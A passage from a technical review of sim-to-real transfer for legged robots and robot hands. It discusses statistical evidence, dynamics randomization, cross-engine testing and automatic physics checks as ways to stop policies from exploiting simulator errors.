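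In the main experiment, which used one training run per method, PhySA cut joint acceleration by 59.5% compared with Prompt2Policy, an earlier method that also uses a vision-language model. When the team trained both methods from scratch with three random seeds, the reduction was 7.2% (p = 0.45). If that p-value comes from the team's usual paired t-test, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 40% reduction to a 26% increase. The three runs therefore cannot show whether PhySA helps, but they make a typical reduction of 59.5% unlikely. The main run also continued from earlier checkpoints, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

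None of the transfer results was significant. In Isaac Lab, with the same humanoid, acceleration fell by 1.0 to 2.2%, with p-values from 0.71 to 0.91. On a simulated Unitree G1, it rose by 3.4% at first, partly because the bonus for staying upright required a torso height of 1.1 m and the G1 stands only 0.79 m tall. With the threshold corrected, acceleration fell by 1.7%. The team then tried 38 settings on the G1, and the best gave a 4.8% reduction with a listed p-value of 0.04. If the team tested each setting separately and none had an effect, about two of the 38 would fall below 0.05 by chance.

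In a shorter experiment with three seeds, PhySA produced significantly less joint acceleration than three other methods, by 26 to 32%. But its humanoid stayed up for only 74 steps on average, compared with 116 to 186 for the others. A check of the joint commands found that its motion was smooth because the policy held most joints almost still, with 93% of commands at their limits. Steady full torque produces little acceleration but would heat a real motor, so low acceleration alone is poor evidence that a gait suits hardware.

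Three runs per method are common in this field, but they can detect only large effects. With three pairs, a paired t-test reaches p = 0.05 only if the average difference within pairs is at least 2.5 times the standard deviation of those differences. With ten pairs, 0.72 times is enough. Seeds matter even more for exploits, because a jittering gait may appear in one run and not in the next. If an exploit appears in 20% of training runs, there is a 51% chance that it will be absent from all three runs. It takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

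## Whether randomizing the dynamics stops exploitation

A penalty makes an exploit expensive in a single simulator. Dynamics randomization changes the simulator from one episode to the next, so an exploit that depends on a particular foot mass or motor delay fails in many of them. At the start of each episode, the training program draws a list of parameters μ (masses, friction coefficients, delays, motor strengths, pushes) and usually keeps it fixed until the episode ends. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average

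E_μ[ J(π, μ) ],

where J(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in the simulator with parameters μ. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm this way. One of their reasons was that policies tend to exploit peculiarities of a simulator to do things that are impossible in reality.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) used the following ranges as a baseline for TOCABI, a 1.8 m humanoid weighing about 100 kg.

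| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Ground friction | 0.6 to 1.4 times the default |
| Mass of each link | 0.6 to 1.4 times the default |
| Centre of mass of each link | Up to 3 cm either way |
| Armature | 0.6 to 1.4 times the default |
| Joint damping | 0 to 2.9 N·m·s/rad added |
| Motor strength | 0.8 to 1.2 times the default |
| Delay | 0 to 10 ms |
| Pushes | Body velocity reset to a random value of up to 0.5 m/s |

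A randomization range set in the training code may never reach the simulator. The code for the tendon-driven robot hand in *Aero Hand Open* (2026) drew a random friction and mass for the cube in the hand but then overwrote both, so every policy trained with a friction of 0.3 and a mass of 69.2 g. The developers list both values as fixed. Logging the values the simulator uses would catch this mistake.

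### When an exploit still pays

Suppose an exploit earns g more than ordinary behaviour in a fraction p of the simulators and c less in the rest. If the policy has to behave the same way in all of them, the exploit raises the average when

p × g > (1 − p) × c,

which is the same as p > c / (g + c).

For example, a foot jitter timed for a 5 ms delay might work only if the delay is within 1 ms of that. If delays are spread evenly from 0 to 10 ms, the jitter works with probability 0.2. If it is 0.5 m/s faster than walking when it works and 0.7 m/s slower when it doesn't, it averages 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.46 m/s slower than walking. Randomization therefore removes the incentive to jitter, which would be 0.5 m/s faster than walking in a simulator with a fixed delay of 5 ms.

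Suppose a robot can wedge one leg against the other so that the overlap correction throws it forward. In the 20% of simulators with the lightest legs, this carries the robot 100 m farther than walking. In the others, the robot falls at once and loses the 20 m it would have walked. On average, the exploit gains 0.2 × 100 = 20 m and loses 0.8 × 20 = 16 m, so training still favors it over walking.

A capped reward prevents the second outcome. For example, the velocity-tracking term in the ANYmal reward is at most 1. If walking scores 0.9, g is at most 0.1. An exploit that scores zero where it fails has c = 0.9, so it has to work in more than 90% of the simulators to beat walking on average.

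Training for the worst cases has a similar effect. EPOpt, which Muratore and colleagues used for comparison, maximizes a policy's average score in the simulators where it scores worst. If those are the worst tenth, an exploit gains nothing unless it works in more than 90% of the simulators. In simulated tests, EPOpt performed somewhat worse under normal conditions but better under difficult ones such as low friction.

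### Errors that every simulator shares

All the simulators in the distribution run the same contact solver, integrator and collision code, so changing the masses and friction coefficients does not change the approximations in that code. The friction pyramid that overstates grip along its diagonals does so at every friction coefficient, and explicit Euler adds energy to a frictionless spring whatever its mass and stiffness. For exploits of such errors, p can be close to 1, so almost any gain is enough.

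Engineers can vary some of these errors too, by randomizing contact stiffness, the physics time step or the number of solver iterations. This is less common. Cha and colleagues note that simulators often do not let users change contact softness during training. Peng's team varied the time between commands but kept the physics step at 2 ms. Training in several physics engines would also vary the simulator code.

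Otherwise, someone has to find and repair each shared error. Dharna and colleagues recount that the hide-and-seek agents kept finding new physics bugs after their developers had fixed an earlier one.

### Policies that can tell simulators apart

The survival condition assumes that the policy behaves the same way under all dynamics, but a policy with memory can infer from the first moments of an episode how heavy an object is or how fast a finger moves, and adapt. For this reason, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, gave their policy a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next.

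The same ability could let a policy try an exploit briefly and continue only if it works. If the trial costs k on average, the exploit pays when

p × g > k.

For the jitter that randomization removed, p × g is 0.10 m/s, so the jitter would again produce a net gain if the trial reduced speed by less than that. This is an inference from how such policies work, and no study appears to have documented a policy doing it.

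The consequences on hardware might be mild, since a policy that tries the jitter on a real floor and doesn't move forward could go back to walking. But the trial could damage the robot, or the robot's first movements could resemble those in a simulator where the exploit works. The simulated score would also be too high, because it includes the episodes in which the exploit succeeded.

### What the theory assumes

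Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove limits on how much a randomized policy loses. They assume that the real world is one of the M simulators used in training and that training finds the best possible policy with memory. Over an episode of H steps, the policy's reward then falls short of the best achievable in the real world by at most the order of

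D √(M³ H log(MH)),

where D bounds the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. This grows more slowly than H, so the loss per step shrinks in long episodes. If every two simulators differ clearly in at least one situation, the loss grows even more slowly, as a power of log H. The proof of that case compares the trained policy with one that first finds out which simulator it is in and then acts optimally for it.

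The first assumption, that the real world is one of the simulators, excludes the exploits that randomization is least able to stop. Under this assumption, anything that works in every simulator also works in reality and is not an exploit. An error in the engine's code is present in every simulator but not in reality, so the theorem does not cover it. The assumption about D can also fail, because a robot that breaks a leg cannot get back to walking.

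With infinitely many simulators, the main term of the bound is divided by the probability of drawing one close to reality. Doubling the ranges of eight independent parameters cuts that probability to 1/256 of its value and makes the term 256 times as large. The actual loss may be far smaller than the bound, but the formula is a reason not to widen ranges unnecessarily.

### Training on a finite sample of simulators

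A training program cannot average over every possible simulator, so it maximizes the average over n sampled ones:

Ĵ_n(π) = (1/n) Σ J(π, μ_i).

A policy can then gain from an exploit that happens to work in unusually many of the sampled simulators. Suppose an exploit works with probability p = 0.1, gains g = 5 when it works and loses c = 1 when it fails. Over the whole distribution, it loses 0.4 on average. In a sample of ten simulators, however, it yields a net gain if it works in at least two, which has a 26% chance of happening. In a sample of 100, it has to work in at least 17, and the chance falls to 2%.

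This kind of luck produces the simulation optimization bias, the expected inflation of the top score. Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias cannot grow as more simulators are sampled. The problem is worse when a program reuses a few sets of parameters than when it draws new ones in every episode, because new draws soon cover thousands of simulators.

Their algorithm, SPOTA, uses extra training runs to estimate the problem. It works as follows.

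1. Train a candidate policy on one sample of simulators.
2. Make several copies of it and train each copy further on its own fresh sample.
3. Run the candidate and each copy in that copy's simulators, with the same starting states and sensor noise, and record how much better the copy does.
4. Average these differences and compute an upper confidence limit by resampling them.
5. If the limit is above a chosen threshold, train a new candidate on a larger sample.

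If the copies reach the best score on their samples, the average difference equals, in expectation, the candidate's true shortfall plus the simulation optimization bias. Neither can be negative, so a small value means both are small. If the copies train badly, the estimate is too low. An exploit that works in every simulator also goes undetected, because the copies use it too.

The team tested the method on a plate that balances a ball, with 40 real runs per policy, and a cart that balances a pole, with 10. Policies trained in a single fixed simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but on hardware they failed in all but two of the ball trials and in every cart trial. Most policies trained with randomized dynamics transferred to hardware. The team suggests that a wrong friction value may explain the ball failures, in which case they would reflect an ordinary reality gap.

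### Evidence from robot arms and hands

In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, a Fetch arm had to push a puck to within 7 cm of a target. They randomized 95 parameters. Link masses ranged from a quarter to four times the default, and joint damping from a fifth to 20 times. They also trained policies with some parameters held fixed.

| Policy | Randomization | Success on the real arm | Trials |
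|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | Everything | 89% | 28 |
| With memory | All but link mass | 64% | 22 |
| With memory | All but puck friction | 48% | 27 |
| With memory | All but time between commands | 29% | 17 |
| With memory | All but sensor noise | 25% | 12 |
| Without memory | Everything | 67% | 12 |
| Without memory | None | 0% | 10 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of randomization, since neither policy had memory. The team did little to calibrate the simulator, so a fixed simulator started at a disadvantage. Varying the time between commands, a simple stand-in for delay, mattered more than varying the masses. The team did not examine whether the failed policies had exploited simulator errors.

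OpenAI applied the idea on a much larger scale to a five-fingered Shadow hand. The 2018 system turned a block to chosen orientations and collected about two years of simulated experience per hour. Andrychowicz and colleagues varied masses by 50% and friction by 30% in either direction. They also added motor backlash, delays and small random forces on the object to cover effects the simulator lacked. They credit the successful transfer to these measures together with calibration, memory and the scale of training.

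A year later the hand solved a Rubik's cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) introduced automatic domain randomization, which widens the range of simulators as training proceeds. The paper reports clear signs that the policy used its memory to learn about its surroundings during each run. The team also remodelled the finger tendons and refitted the hand's dynamics, which improved performance significantly, so wide randomization did not replace an accurate model.

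In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) tested a simpler method that keeps the simulator's parameters fixed and applies random forces at every time step. They compared it with randomized parameters on three Sawyer arm tasks: reaching a point, pushing a puck, and tilting a plate to slide an object to a goal. They reported real-world success rates for policies without memory.

| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding |
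|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed simulator | 19% | 19% | 0% |
| Randomized parameters | 62% | 33% | 0% |
| Random forces | 86% | 81% | 14% |

The policies from the fixed simulator had succeeded every time in simulation. Reaching and pushing had 21 real runs per policy, and sliding had seven. The randomized version had up to 67 parameters and took several days to tune, while the forces took a few hours. The team deliberately limited task-specific tuning, so more work on the ranges might have narrowed the difference.

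Policies with memory mostly did worse in these tests, but they did better in Peng's. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that their episodes of six to eight seconds were too short for a policy to learn about its simulator. Peng's simulated episodes lasted only about four seconds, so short episodes cannot be the whole explanation.

All these experiments measured transfer. To measure exploitation, a team could start from a simulator with a known exploit, train many policies with randomization ranges of several widths, and count how many still use the exploit.

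### Perturbing the torque

Randomizing a parameter has the same effect as adding an extra torque to each joint. Cha and colleagues show this by moving the changes in mass, friction and damping to one side of the equations of motion. The form of those equations limits which extra torques randomization can produce. For instance, no choice of mass or damping makes a rigid gearbox springy.

To produce other errors, the team drew random weights for a small neural network at the start of each episode and never trained it. The network took the simulated robot's state as input and added up to 50 N·m to each joint and up to 80 N to the body. Each episode therefore had a different error that depended on the robot's state, whereas ordinary random forces do not. The team kept random delays but dropped the other ranges in the table for TOCABI.

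They compared three training methods over several training runs each.

| Test | Randomized parameters | Random forces | Random torque networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated springs in the joints, 0.8 m/s commanded | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Simulated soft, rough ground and altered feet | All three fell within 6 s | Two of three fell | None fell |
| Simulation with ranges 10% wider than in training | 89.5% success | 77.9% success | 98.4% success |
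| Real robot on a laboratory floor | Walked | Walked | Walked |
| Real robot on a 6 cm gym mat | All fell | Some failed | All succeeded |

The new method clearly helped with soft ground and springy joints, neither of which appeared in training. However, the policy trained with randomized parameters was a weak baseline in the first test, averaging only 0.42 m/s even before the team added the springs.

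None of these tests concerned exploits. Random torques should disturb a foot jitter that needs precise timing, but they don't correct the contact solver's errors. The team also perturbed only half of the simulated robots, because otherwise the policy did not learn a proper gait. An exploit that works on every unperturbed robot has p of at least 0.5, so it survives whenever g is larger than c.

The policy's memory could make this worse. Its recurrent network is trained to reconstruct information that the real robot cannot sense, including the added torques. In principle, the policy could detect which episodes are unperturbed and use an exploit only in those.

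### Whether walking robots need it

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, trained the four-legged Laikago robot without randomization, and it trotted and paced on hardware. In simulation, the trotting policies tolerated about 9 kg of extra mass and the pacing policies 20 kg, and both tolerated delays of up to 17 ms. This left plenty of margin, since the real robot's delay was under 4 ms and the manufacturer's figure for its body mass is typically accurate to within 5%.

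Randomization also did not fix two poor designs, which failed both with and without it. Policies without a measurement of the body's velocity often fell sideways on the real robot. Policies with PD gains four times as stiff sometimes kicked backwards when a foot had not yet reached the ground.

With the original design, randomization lowered the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s. It clearly helped with only one parameter, delay. Training with delays of up to 20 ms raised the longest tolerable delay from 17 to 32 ms, both in simulation and on the robot. Xie and colleagues therefore advise randomizing only the parameters that cause failures in tests.

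Xie and colleagues' result is weak evidence about exploits, because their reward gave the robot little opportunity to benefit from them. It rewarded the robot for copying the joint angles, position and orientation of a rough reference gait. A gait with a jittering foot would lose part of that reward, but it could score highest under a reward for speed alone. They also expect a larger reality gap for running and jumping.

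### Wide ranges or careful measurement

A policy that has to work in very different simulators often becomes cautious. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that more randomization made a racing policy more robust but limited its performance. Randomization can also lower the success rate in simulation. In the Sawyer experiment, the pushing policy without memory succeeded in 55% of simulated trials with randomized parameters, compared with 100% in the fixed simulator.

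Widening the randomization ranges gradually makes learning easier. *DextrAH-RGB* (2024), which trains a robot hand to grasp objects, starts with fixed object mass and friction. By the end of training, the mass varies from half to three times its original value, and static friction varies from 0.3 to 1.2. But while the ranges are narrow, an exploit works in nearly every episode, so the policy may learn it early and have to unlearn it later.

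Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) write in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that heavy randomization has fallen out of practice because it makes policies too conservative, and that teams now prefer careful system identification. Several of them work at Apptronik, which builds the Apollo humanoid. They also see a drawback in identification, which ties a team to one simulator, so they propose dividing training between two. The ANYmal policy that walked with PACE's fitted joints and no randomized dynamics supports their preference for identification. But they overstate how far the field has moved away from randomization. Cha and colleagues, also writing in 2026, call domain randomization the most widely adopted method of transfer.

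One argument for randomizing widely is that some quantities are impossible to measure in advance, such as the properties of the soil in front of an excavator. In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026), a policy trained with randomization cleared obstacles in more than 90% of trials, both on a real excavator and in a second simulator that models soil more accurately. A policy trained without the main part of the randomization succeeded in less than 20% of trials in both settings. Peng's arm also worked despite poor calibration.

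An engineer can combine the two approaches by centring each range on a measured value and making it as wide as the remaining uncertainty. But narrow ranges give less protection against exploits. If measurements show that the delay is between 4 and 6 ms, the jitter from the first example gains 0.5 m/s in every simulator. The engineer then has to remove the jitter by correcting the contact settings or penalizing the motion.

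## Testing and training one policy in several physics engines

Randomizing the dynamics varies the numbers inside one physics engine but leaves its code unchanged. Running the policy in another engine changes the code too, so behaviour that depends on an error in the first engine's contact solver or integrator may stop working. Roboticists call this a sim-to-sim test. Suppose engines A and B misjudge a policy's real score by error_A(π) and error_B(π). The two simulated scores then differ by

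J_A(π) − J_B(π) = error_A(π) − error_B(π).

Subtracting a policy's score in one engine from its score in another cancels the real score and any error that both engines share, so the difference does not measure real performance. A large difference indicates that at least one engine is wrong, but a small one rules out only the exploits that the engines do not share.

### Running the test

The engineer first gives both engines the same masses, PD gains, friction, armature, torque limits and delays. The control software should also stay the same. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) runs the same software in MuJoCo and on a real four-legged robot with an arm, replacing only the layer that exchanges signals with the motors and sensors.

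Engines also differ in how they order and label data. Isaac Gym lists a robot's joints limb by limb, whereas Isaac Sim lists all the joints nearest the body first, according to NVIDIA's *Transferring Policies from Isaac Gym Preview Releases*. Without a conversion, a quadruped's policy would send the command for one leg's thigh to another leg's hip. Isaac Lab 3.0 also changed the order of the four numbers that describe orientation from (w, x, y, z) to (x, y, z, w), according to NVIDIA's *Isaac Lab 3.0 Beta*. An upright robot is (1, 0, 0, 0) in the old order, but the same numbers describe an upside-down robot in the new one.

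To catch such mistakes, Flores Alvarez and colleagues fed the same recorded joint and body states through the code that prepares the policy's inputs in each engine. The results agreed to within rounding error. This check does not involve the physics, so any disagreement must come from the conversion.

Next, the engineer replays a recorded list of commands in both engines and compares the motion. A replay cannot correct the robot's balance, so small differences grow quickly. For a robot that balances like an upright pendulum 1 m tall, a 1 mm difference in lean grows to about 11 mm after one second and 26 cm after two. It is therefore better to compare the joints' motion first with the robot hanging in the air, and then for only the first fraction of a second on the ground.

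Finally, the policy runs in closed loop, reacting to observations from the new engine. Tests in both engines should use the same starting states, velocity commands and scoring formula, and run for enough episodes to reveal occasional falls.

### Telling an exploit from a mistake

A policy can fail in the second engine because of a conversion mistake, because it is sensitive to any change in the dynamics, or because it was exploiting the first engine. A few further checks help to separate these explanations. The table gives the expected results, but no study appears to have tested these predictions systematically.

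| Check | Conversion mistake | Sensitive policy | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed recorded states to both input programs | Results may differ | Results agree | Results agree |
| Run a policy known to work on hardware in the second engine | Probably fails | Works | Works |
| Change mass, friction and delay slightly in the first engine | Policy works | Policy fails | Policy often works |
| Shorten the time step and tighten the solver in the first engine | Score holds | Score may fall | Score falls |

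Some exploits need precise timing, so they fail the third check as well. Watching the motion then helps, because a policy that stumbles in the second engine looks different from one that vibrates its feet in both engines but moves forward in only one.

As a hypothetical example of how much a single test can reveal, suppose 100 of 1,000 policies rely on an exploit. In the second engine, 70% of those fail, and 20% of the other policies fail because they are sensitive to the change. That makes 70 exploiting policies and 180 others, so only 28% of the policies that fail rely on an exploit. Of the 750 that pass, 30 rely on one, so a pass lowers the probability of an exploit from 10% to 4%.

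NVIDIA's *Sim-to-Sim Policy Transfer* says policies that pass sim-to-sim tests are much more likely to succeed on real robots. That is plausible, but the guide gives no hardware data to support it.

### Which engines users can swap

Switching engines used to mean rebuilding the robot and the task. Isaac Lab 3.0, which NVIDIA presented in November 2026, lets researchers switch between PhysX and Newton, as Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, reports. NVIDIA's *Physics Backends* lists these options:

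| Engine in Isaac Lab 3.0 | Main solver | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX | TGS | Stable, the default |
| Newton | MuJoCo-Warp, a version of MuJoCo for graphics cards | Beta |
| Newton | Kamino | Beta |
| OvPhysX | PhysX's TGS or PGS | Highly experimental |

The user chooses the engine when the simulation starts, and a task can include ready-made settings for several engines. NVIDIA's transfer guide includes joint-order files for the ANYmal D and three Unitree robots, and NVIDIA has tested transfer in both directions on all four.

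*PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the frameworks HumanoidVerse, which switches between Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis, and RoboVerse, which puts a common interface over several engines.

Two engines with different names may not provide independent tests. Newton's main solver comes from MuJoCo, so a policy that exploits MuJoCo's soft contacts may also pass in Newton. Pairing PhysX with MuJoCo, or MuJoCo-Warp with Kamino, varies the contact model more.

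Less similar engines are also harder to match. NVIDIA's *Solver Comparison* warns that contact, friction and stabilization differ enough between solvers that a task usually needs retuning when it moves to another one. Retuning can undermine the test, because the policy can't fail if an engineer keeps adjusting the second engine until the policy works. It is safer to fit the settings to recordings of the real robot, or to a simple motion such as a sliding box, before running the policy.

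### What tests in a second engine have found

Flores Alvarez and colleagues trained their 270 g quadruped in Isaac Gym and replayed its motion in MuJoCo and Isaac Lab. Isaac Gym failed when their code commanded joint torques directly. It held each torque on the very light lower legs for a 2 ms step, compared with 1 ms in MuJoCo. The team attributes the failure to how the held torque interacted with Isaac Gym's contact solver. Because the engines and time steps both differed, the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

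The team found the problem before using hardware and switched to training with target angles, the same input the real servos accept. The final policy walked on the robot, with a typical speed error of 0.037 m/s at a commanded speed of 0.15 m/s. The artifact was a simulation failure, and the team does not report that a policy earned reward from it. All three simulators also used the same fitted motor model, so replaying between them could not have exposed an error in that model.

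The zero-armature problem in *SKooP* appeared when a policy trained in Isaac Gym to balance a quadruped on its hind legs was run in MuJoCo. With some armature added in MuJoCo, the robot stayed up, although the policy had trained without any. Its errors in following forward and sideways speed commands were slightly smaller in MuJoCo than in Isaac Gym, but its mean squared error in turning speed was 1.8 to 3.2 times as large, a difference that counting only falls would have missed.

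#### Tuning the friction until the error disappears

Liu and colleagues tested an Isaac Gym policy on a simulated Unitree B1 quadruped with an arm. The robot followed a 23-second series of velocity commands with its arm low, in the middle or high. With the arm low, the robot in Isaac Gym kept twisting from side to side even when commanded to stand still, with a typical turning error of 0.30 rad/s. In MuJoCo the motion was smoother, but the feet slid while the robot stood.

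The team then raised MuJoCo's impratio, the ratio of friction stiffness to normal stiffness, from 1 to 100. The sliding almost stopped, and the errors while standing fell to 0.00 m/s and 0.00 rad/s. Liu and colleagues call these errors artificially low because they result from unrealistic traction, not a more robust policy.

They are right that the setting can't make a policy more robust. But raising impratio is one of the remedies for creep that MuJoCo's developers suggest, and it does not raise the friction coefficient. The team did not measure foot slip on the real robot, so the higher setting may be closer to reality than the default. The effect was small outside the standing phases. Averaged over all the motions, the error in forward speed fell from 0.123 to 0.109 m/s with the arm in the middle and rose from 0.113 to 0.118 m/s with the arm low.

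Neither engine predicted the real robot's behaviour well. On hardware, the body shook when the arm was high, although that pose had been one of the steadier ones in Isaac Gym. With the arm low, the robot was slower but did not show the persistent twisting. The team gives no error figures for these hardware results, only descriptions.

#### Testing in both directions

If a policy does worse in a second engine than in the one it was trained in, the second engine may simply be harder. In that case, policies trained in the second engine should do as well or better when tested in the first. If policies from both engines do worse when tested in the other, each has probably adapted to the engine it was trained in.

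*UniLab* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained policies in a version of MuJoCo and in another engine, MotrixSim, then tested them in both. The policies controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid in four tasks (walking, dancing, a shuttle run and a flip off a wall), with 100 test episodes per combination. The walking, dancing and flip policies succeeded in every episode in both engines. In the shuttle run, the success rate of the policy trained in MotrixSim fell from 100% to 92% in MuJoCo, and that of the policy trained in MuJoCo fell from 97% to 91% in MotrixSim. The first drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the second could be.

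In the flip task, the average error in joint position rose by 33% in one direction and 44% in the other, but no episode failed, so success rates alone would have missed this. All three tracking tasks rewarded the robot for following a reference motion, which leaves less room for exploits than a reward for speed.

Jia and colleagues report that MotrixSim lacks some kinds of randomization that MuJoCo supports, such as varying armature. UniLab skips most unsupported settings and records them in a log. Two policies trained in the two engines from the same configuration file may therefore have trained on different ranges of robots, so engineers should check the log before attributing a difference between them to the physics.

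### Training in several engines at once

Lei and colleagues use several engines during training. In PolySim, one learning program collects data from separate simulation programs, each running its own engine, and uses all of it to update a single policy. Each simulated robot stays in one engine. A translation layer matches friction, gains, time steps and joint limits as closely as the engines allow.

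The team trained the Unitree G1 to copy 14 recorded motions and tested it in MuJoCo, a simulator not used in training. A run failed if the average error in body position exceeded 0.5 m. The team did not randomize physical parameters in this comparison.

| Training engines | Success in Isaac Gym | Success in Isaac Sim | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32% | 50% |
| Isaac Sim | 14% | 96% | 4% |
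| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 12% |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 40% | 100% | 10% |
| All three | 93% | 100% | 56% |

The paper's headline gain of 52.8% is in percentage points and compares training in all three engines with training in Isaac Sim alone, which had the lowest score in MuJoCo. Compared with training in Isaac Gym alone, the gain is only 6.4 points. The reported rates are consistent with ten runs of each motion. If so, 6.4 points is nine runs out of 140, a difference that could easily be chance.

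Policies transferred poorly between Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim, which is surprising because both use PhysX. Policies trained in Isaac Gym did better in MuJoCo than in Isaac Sim. Different contact theories can't explain that, so differences in settings, software versions or the translation layer probably account for much of the gap. Part of PolySim's benefit may therefore come from varying those details, which an engineer could also do within one engine.

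Training in the engines one after another worked less well. In a comparison on five motions, it raised success in unfamiliar engines by at most 4.9 points and lowered it in Isaac Gym and MuJoCo. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the policy forgetting what it learned in earlier engines.

The evidence against ordinary randomization comes from a single motion. Policies trained with randomized parameters in Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim succeeded in 10% of MuJoCo runs, as did a policy trained in both engines. Adding Genesis as a third training engine raised the rate to 100%. Every policy the team tried on the real G1 worked, but those policies had trained with both randomized parameters and several engines, and the team reports no G1 results for a single-engine policy.

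Mixing engines also adds training time. One training iteration took 5.0 seconds with all three engines, only 0.3 seconds longer than with Genesis alone, but 2.4 times as long as with Isaac Gym alone.

### When a mixture is closer to reality

Lei and colleagues also offer a theorem. They define an engine's gap as the largest difference between simulated and real scores over all policies:

G(P) = max over π of | J_P(π) − J_real(π) |.

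They bound it by

G(P) ≤ γ L Δ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and L limits how fast future reward can change with the robot's state. Δ is the largest Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, over every state and command. The theorem states that a mixture of engines has a gap no larger than that of the best single engine.

The proof assumes that some mixture of engines is closer to reality than any single engine. This assumption fails when one engine is already exact, because its gap is zero and giving any weight to an engine that scores policies wrongly can only make the gap larger. It would be best to put all the weight on the exact engine, but nobody knows in advance which engine that is.

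The assumption can fail even when reality lies exactly between two engines. Suppose a real foot slips 1 cm, while one engine predicts 0 cm and the other 2 cm. A mixture that picks an engine at random for each step predicts either 0 or 2 cm, so it is always 1 cm off. Its Wasserstein distance from reality is therefore 1 cm, the same as for each engine alone. Mixing lowers Δ in such cases only if the engines make their worst errors in different situations. If one engine is exact in stance and 4 mm off at impacts, and the other is the reverse, an equal mixture is 2 mm off on average in both situations, half the worst error of either engine.

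The proof also compares upper bounds on the gaps and wrongly assumes that the gaps reach them. A smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller gap, because an engine can differ greatly from reality in ways that hardly affect the reward.

PolySim's actual training does not mix engines at every step. It averages scores from whole episodes in separate engines, so the error in the training score is

w_1 error_1(π) + w_2 error_2(π) + …,

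where the weights w_i are the engines' shares of the training. Here errors of opposite sign do cancel. If a gait really moves at 1.0 m/s and two engines give 1.2 and 0.8 m/s, the average is exactly right. If the first engine gives 1.0 and the second 0.8, the average is 0.9, which is worse than the first engine alone. The average is never further off than the worst engine, so mixing works as insurance for an engineer who can't tell which engine to trust.

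The survival condition for randomized dynamics gives a clearer prediction about exploits. If training uses three engines equally, an exploit that works in only one of them raises average reward only if it gains more than twice as much there as it loses in each of the others. If two of the engines share the error, the exploit raises average reward when its gain in each of those two is more than half its loss in the third. Adding an engine closely related to an existing one can therefore increase the average reward from an exploit. As with randomized parameters, this assumes that the policy cannot tell the engines apart.

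### Learning in an idealized simulator first

Morgenstein and colleagues, who want to divide training between two simulators, argue that a realistic simulator can make learning harder, especially for large robots. During training, a policy explores by adding random changes to its target angles, and the PD controller converts each change into torque. If every length of a robot grows by a factor of c, its mass and available motor torque grow by c³, but the gain needed to hold it up grows by c⁴. A robot twice as large needs 16 times the gain but has only 8 times the torque, so a random change half as large is enough to push its motors to their limits.

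In June 2026 they described their alternative, which has three steps:

1. Train a policy in Isaac Lab on a simplified model of the Apollo humanoid, with low gains and no joint friction, delay, torque limits or speed limits. At the same time, train a second network to predict the robot's next joint angles, body pose and foot contacts.
2. Freeze the second network and use its predictions as a reference motion in a MuJoCo model that the team has checked against hardware. Train a new policy there, with the real robot's high gains, to imitate that motion.
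3. Run the new policy on Apollo without further training.

The idealized simulator allows every exploit that perfect motors make possible. The first policy's commands never reach the robot, so an exploit that consists only of impossible torques does not transfer. But a motion that depends on such torques remains in the reference, and the second policy must then either give up some imitation reward or find an error in MuJoCo that lets it follow the motion. The imitation reward limits its freedom to exploit such errors, but the method's safety still depends on the second simulator.

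Apptronik reports one case study, in which Apollo walked. The paper plots the second network's predictions against the simulated joint positions but gives no success rates on hardware and no comparison with a policy trained directly in MuJoCo. The case study shows that the method can work on a large humanoid, but not that it produces better gaits or leaves fewer exploits.

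## Automatic checks for physically impossible motion

A program can check every simulated step against the laws of physics, looking for energy that no motor supplied or an overlap that no motion could have produced. These laws provide a fixed reference, whereas running a policy in a second engine can show that the two engines disagree but not which one is wrong. Engineers can run the check during training or afterwards on recorded episodes.

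### Tests for each physics step

Energy accounting covers the widest range of errors. Let E be the kinetic energy of all the bodies, plus their gravitational energy and any energy stored in springs. For each step, the monitor computes

excess = E_after − E_before − W_motors − W_outside,

where W_motors is the work done by the motors and W_outside is the work done by outside forces, such as a push. Friction and impacts against a fixed floor can only remove energy, so an excess clearly above zero means that the simulator created some.

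The work each motor does in a time step is its torque times the length of the step times the average of the joint speeds before and after the step. A monitor that used only the speed before the step would count no motor work when a joint starts from rest, so it would flag every such start.

An energy check can miss small gains when ordinary losses offset them. If a foot loses 3 J in a landing and the overlap correction adds 2 J, the monitor records only a 1 J loss. The check also misses the error when a damping torque, held constant between updates, drives a light joint back and forth faster and faster. The torque does work on the joint, so the energy balances, and only a limit on motor speed or power would catch the error.

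| Check | Condition | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid numbers | Every value is finite | Any error that leaves finite values |
| Energy | Excess below a tolerance | Too much grip, passing through walls, gains hidden by losses |
| Momentum | Mass × change in velocity = time step × (weight + contact forces + outside forces) | False contacts |
| Penetration | Overlap below a limit | Jumping a thin wall between steps, creep |
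| Friction cone | Friction ≤ μ × normal force | Wrong μ, wrong direction, creep |
| Speed and acceleration | Within motor limits, or within free-fall speed for loose objects | Slow errors such as hovering and sticking |

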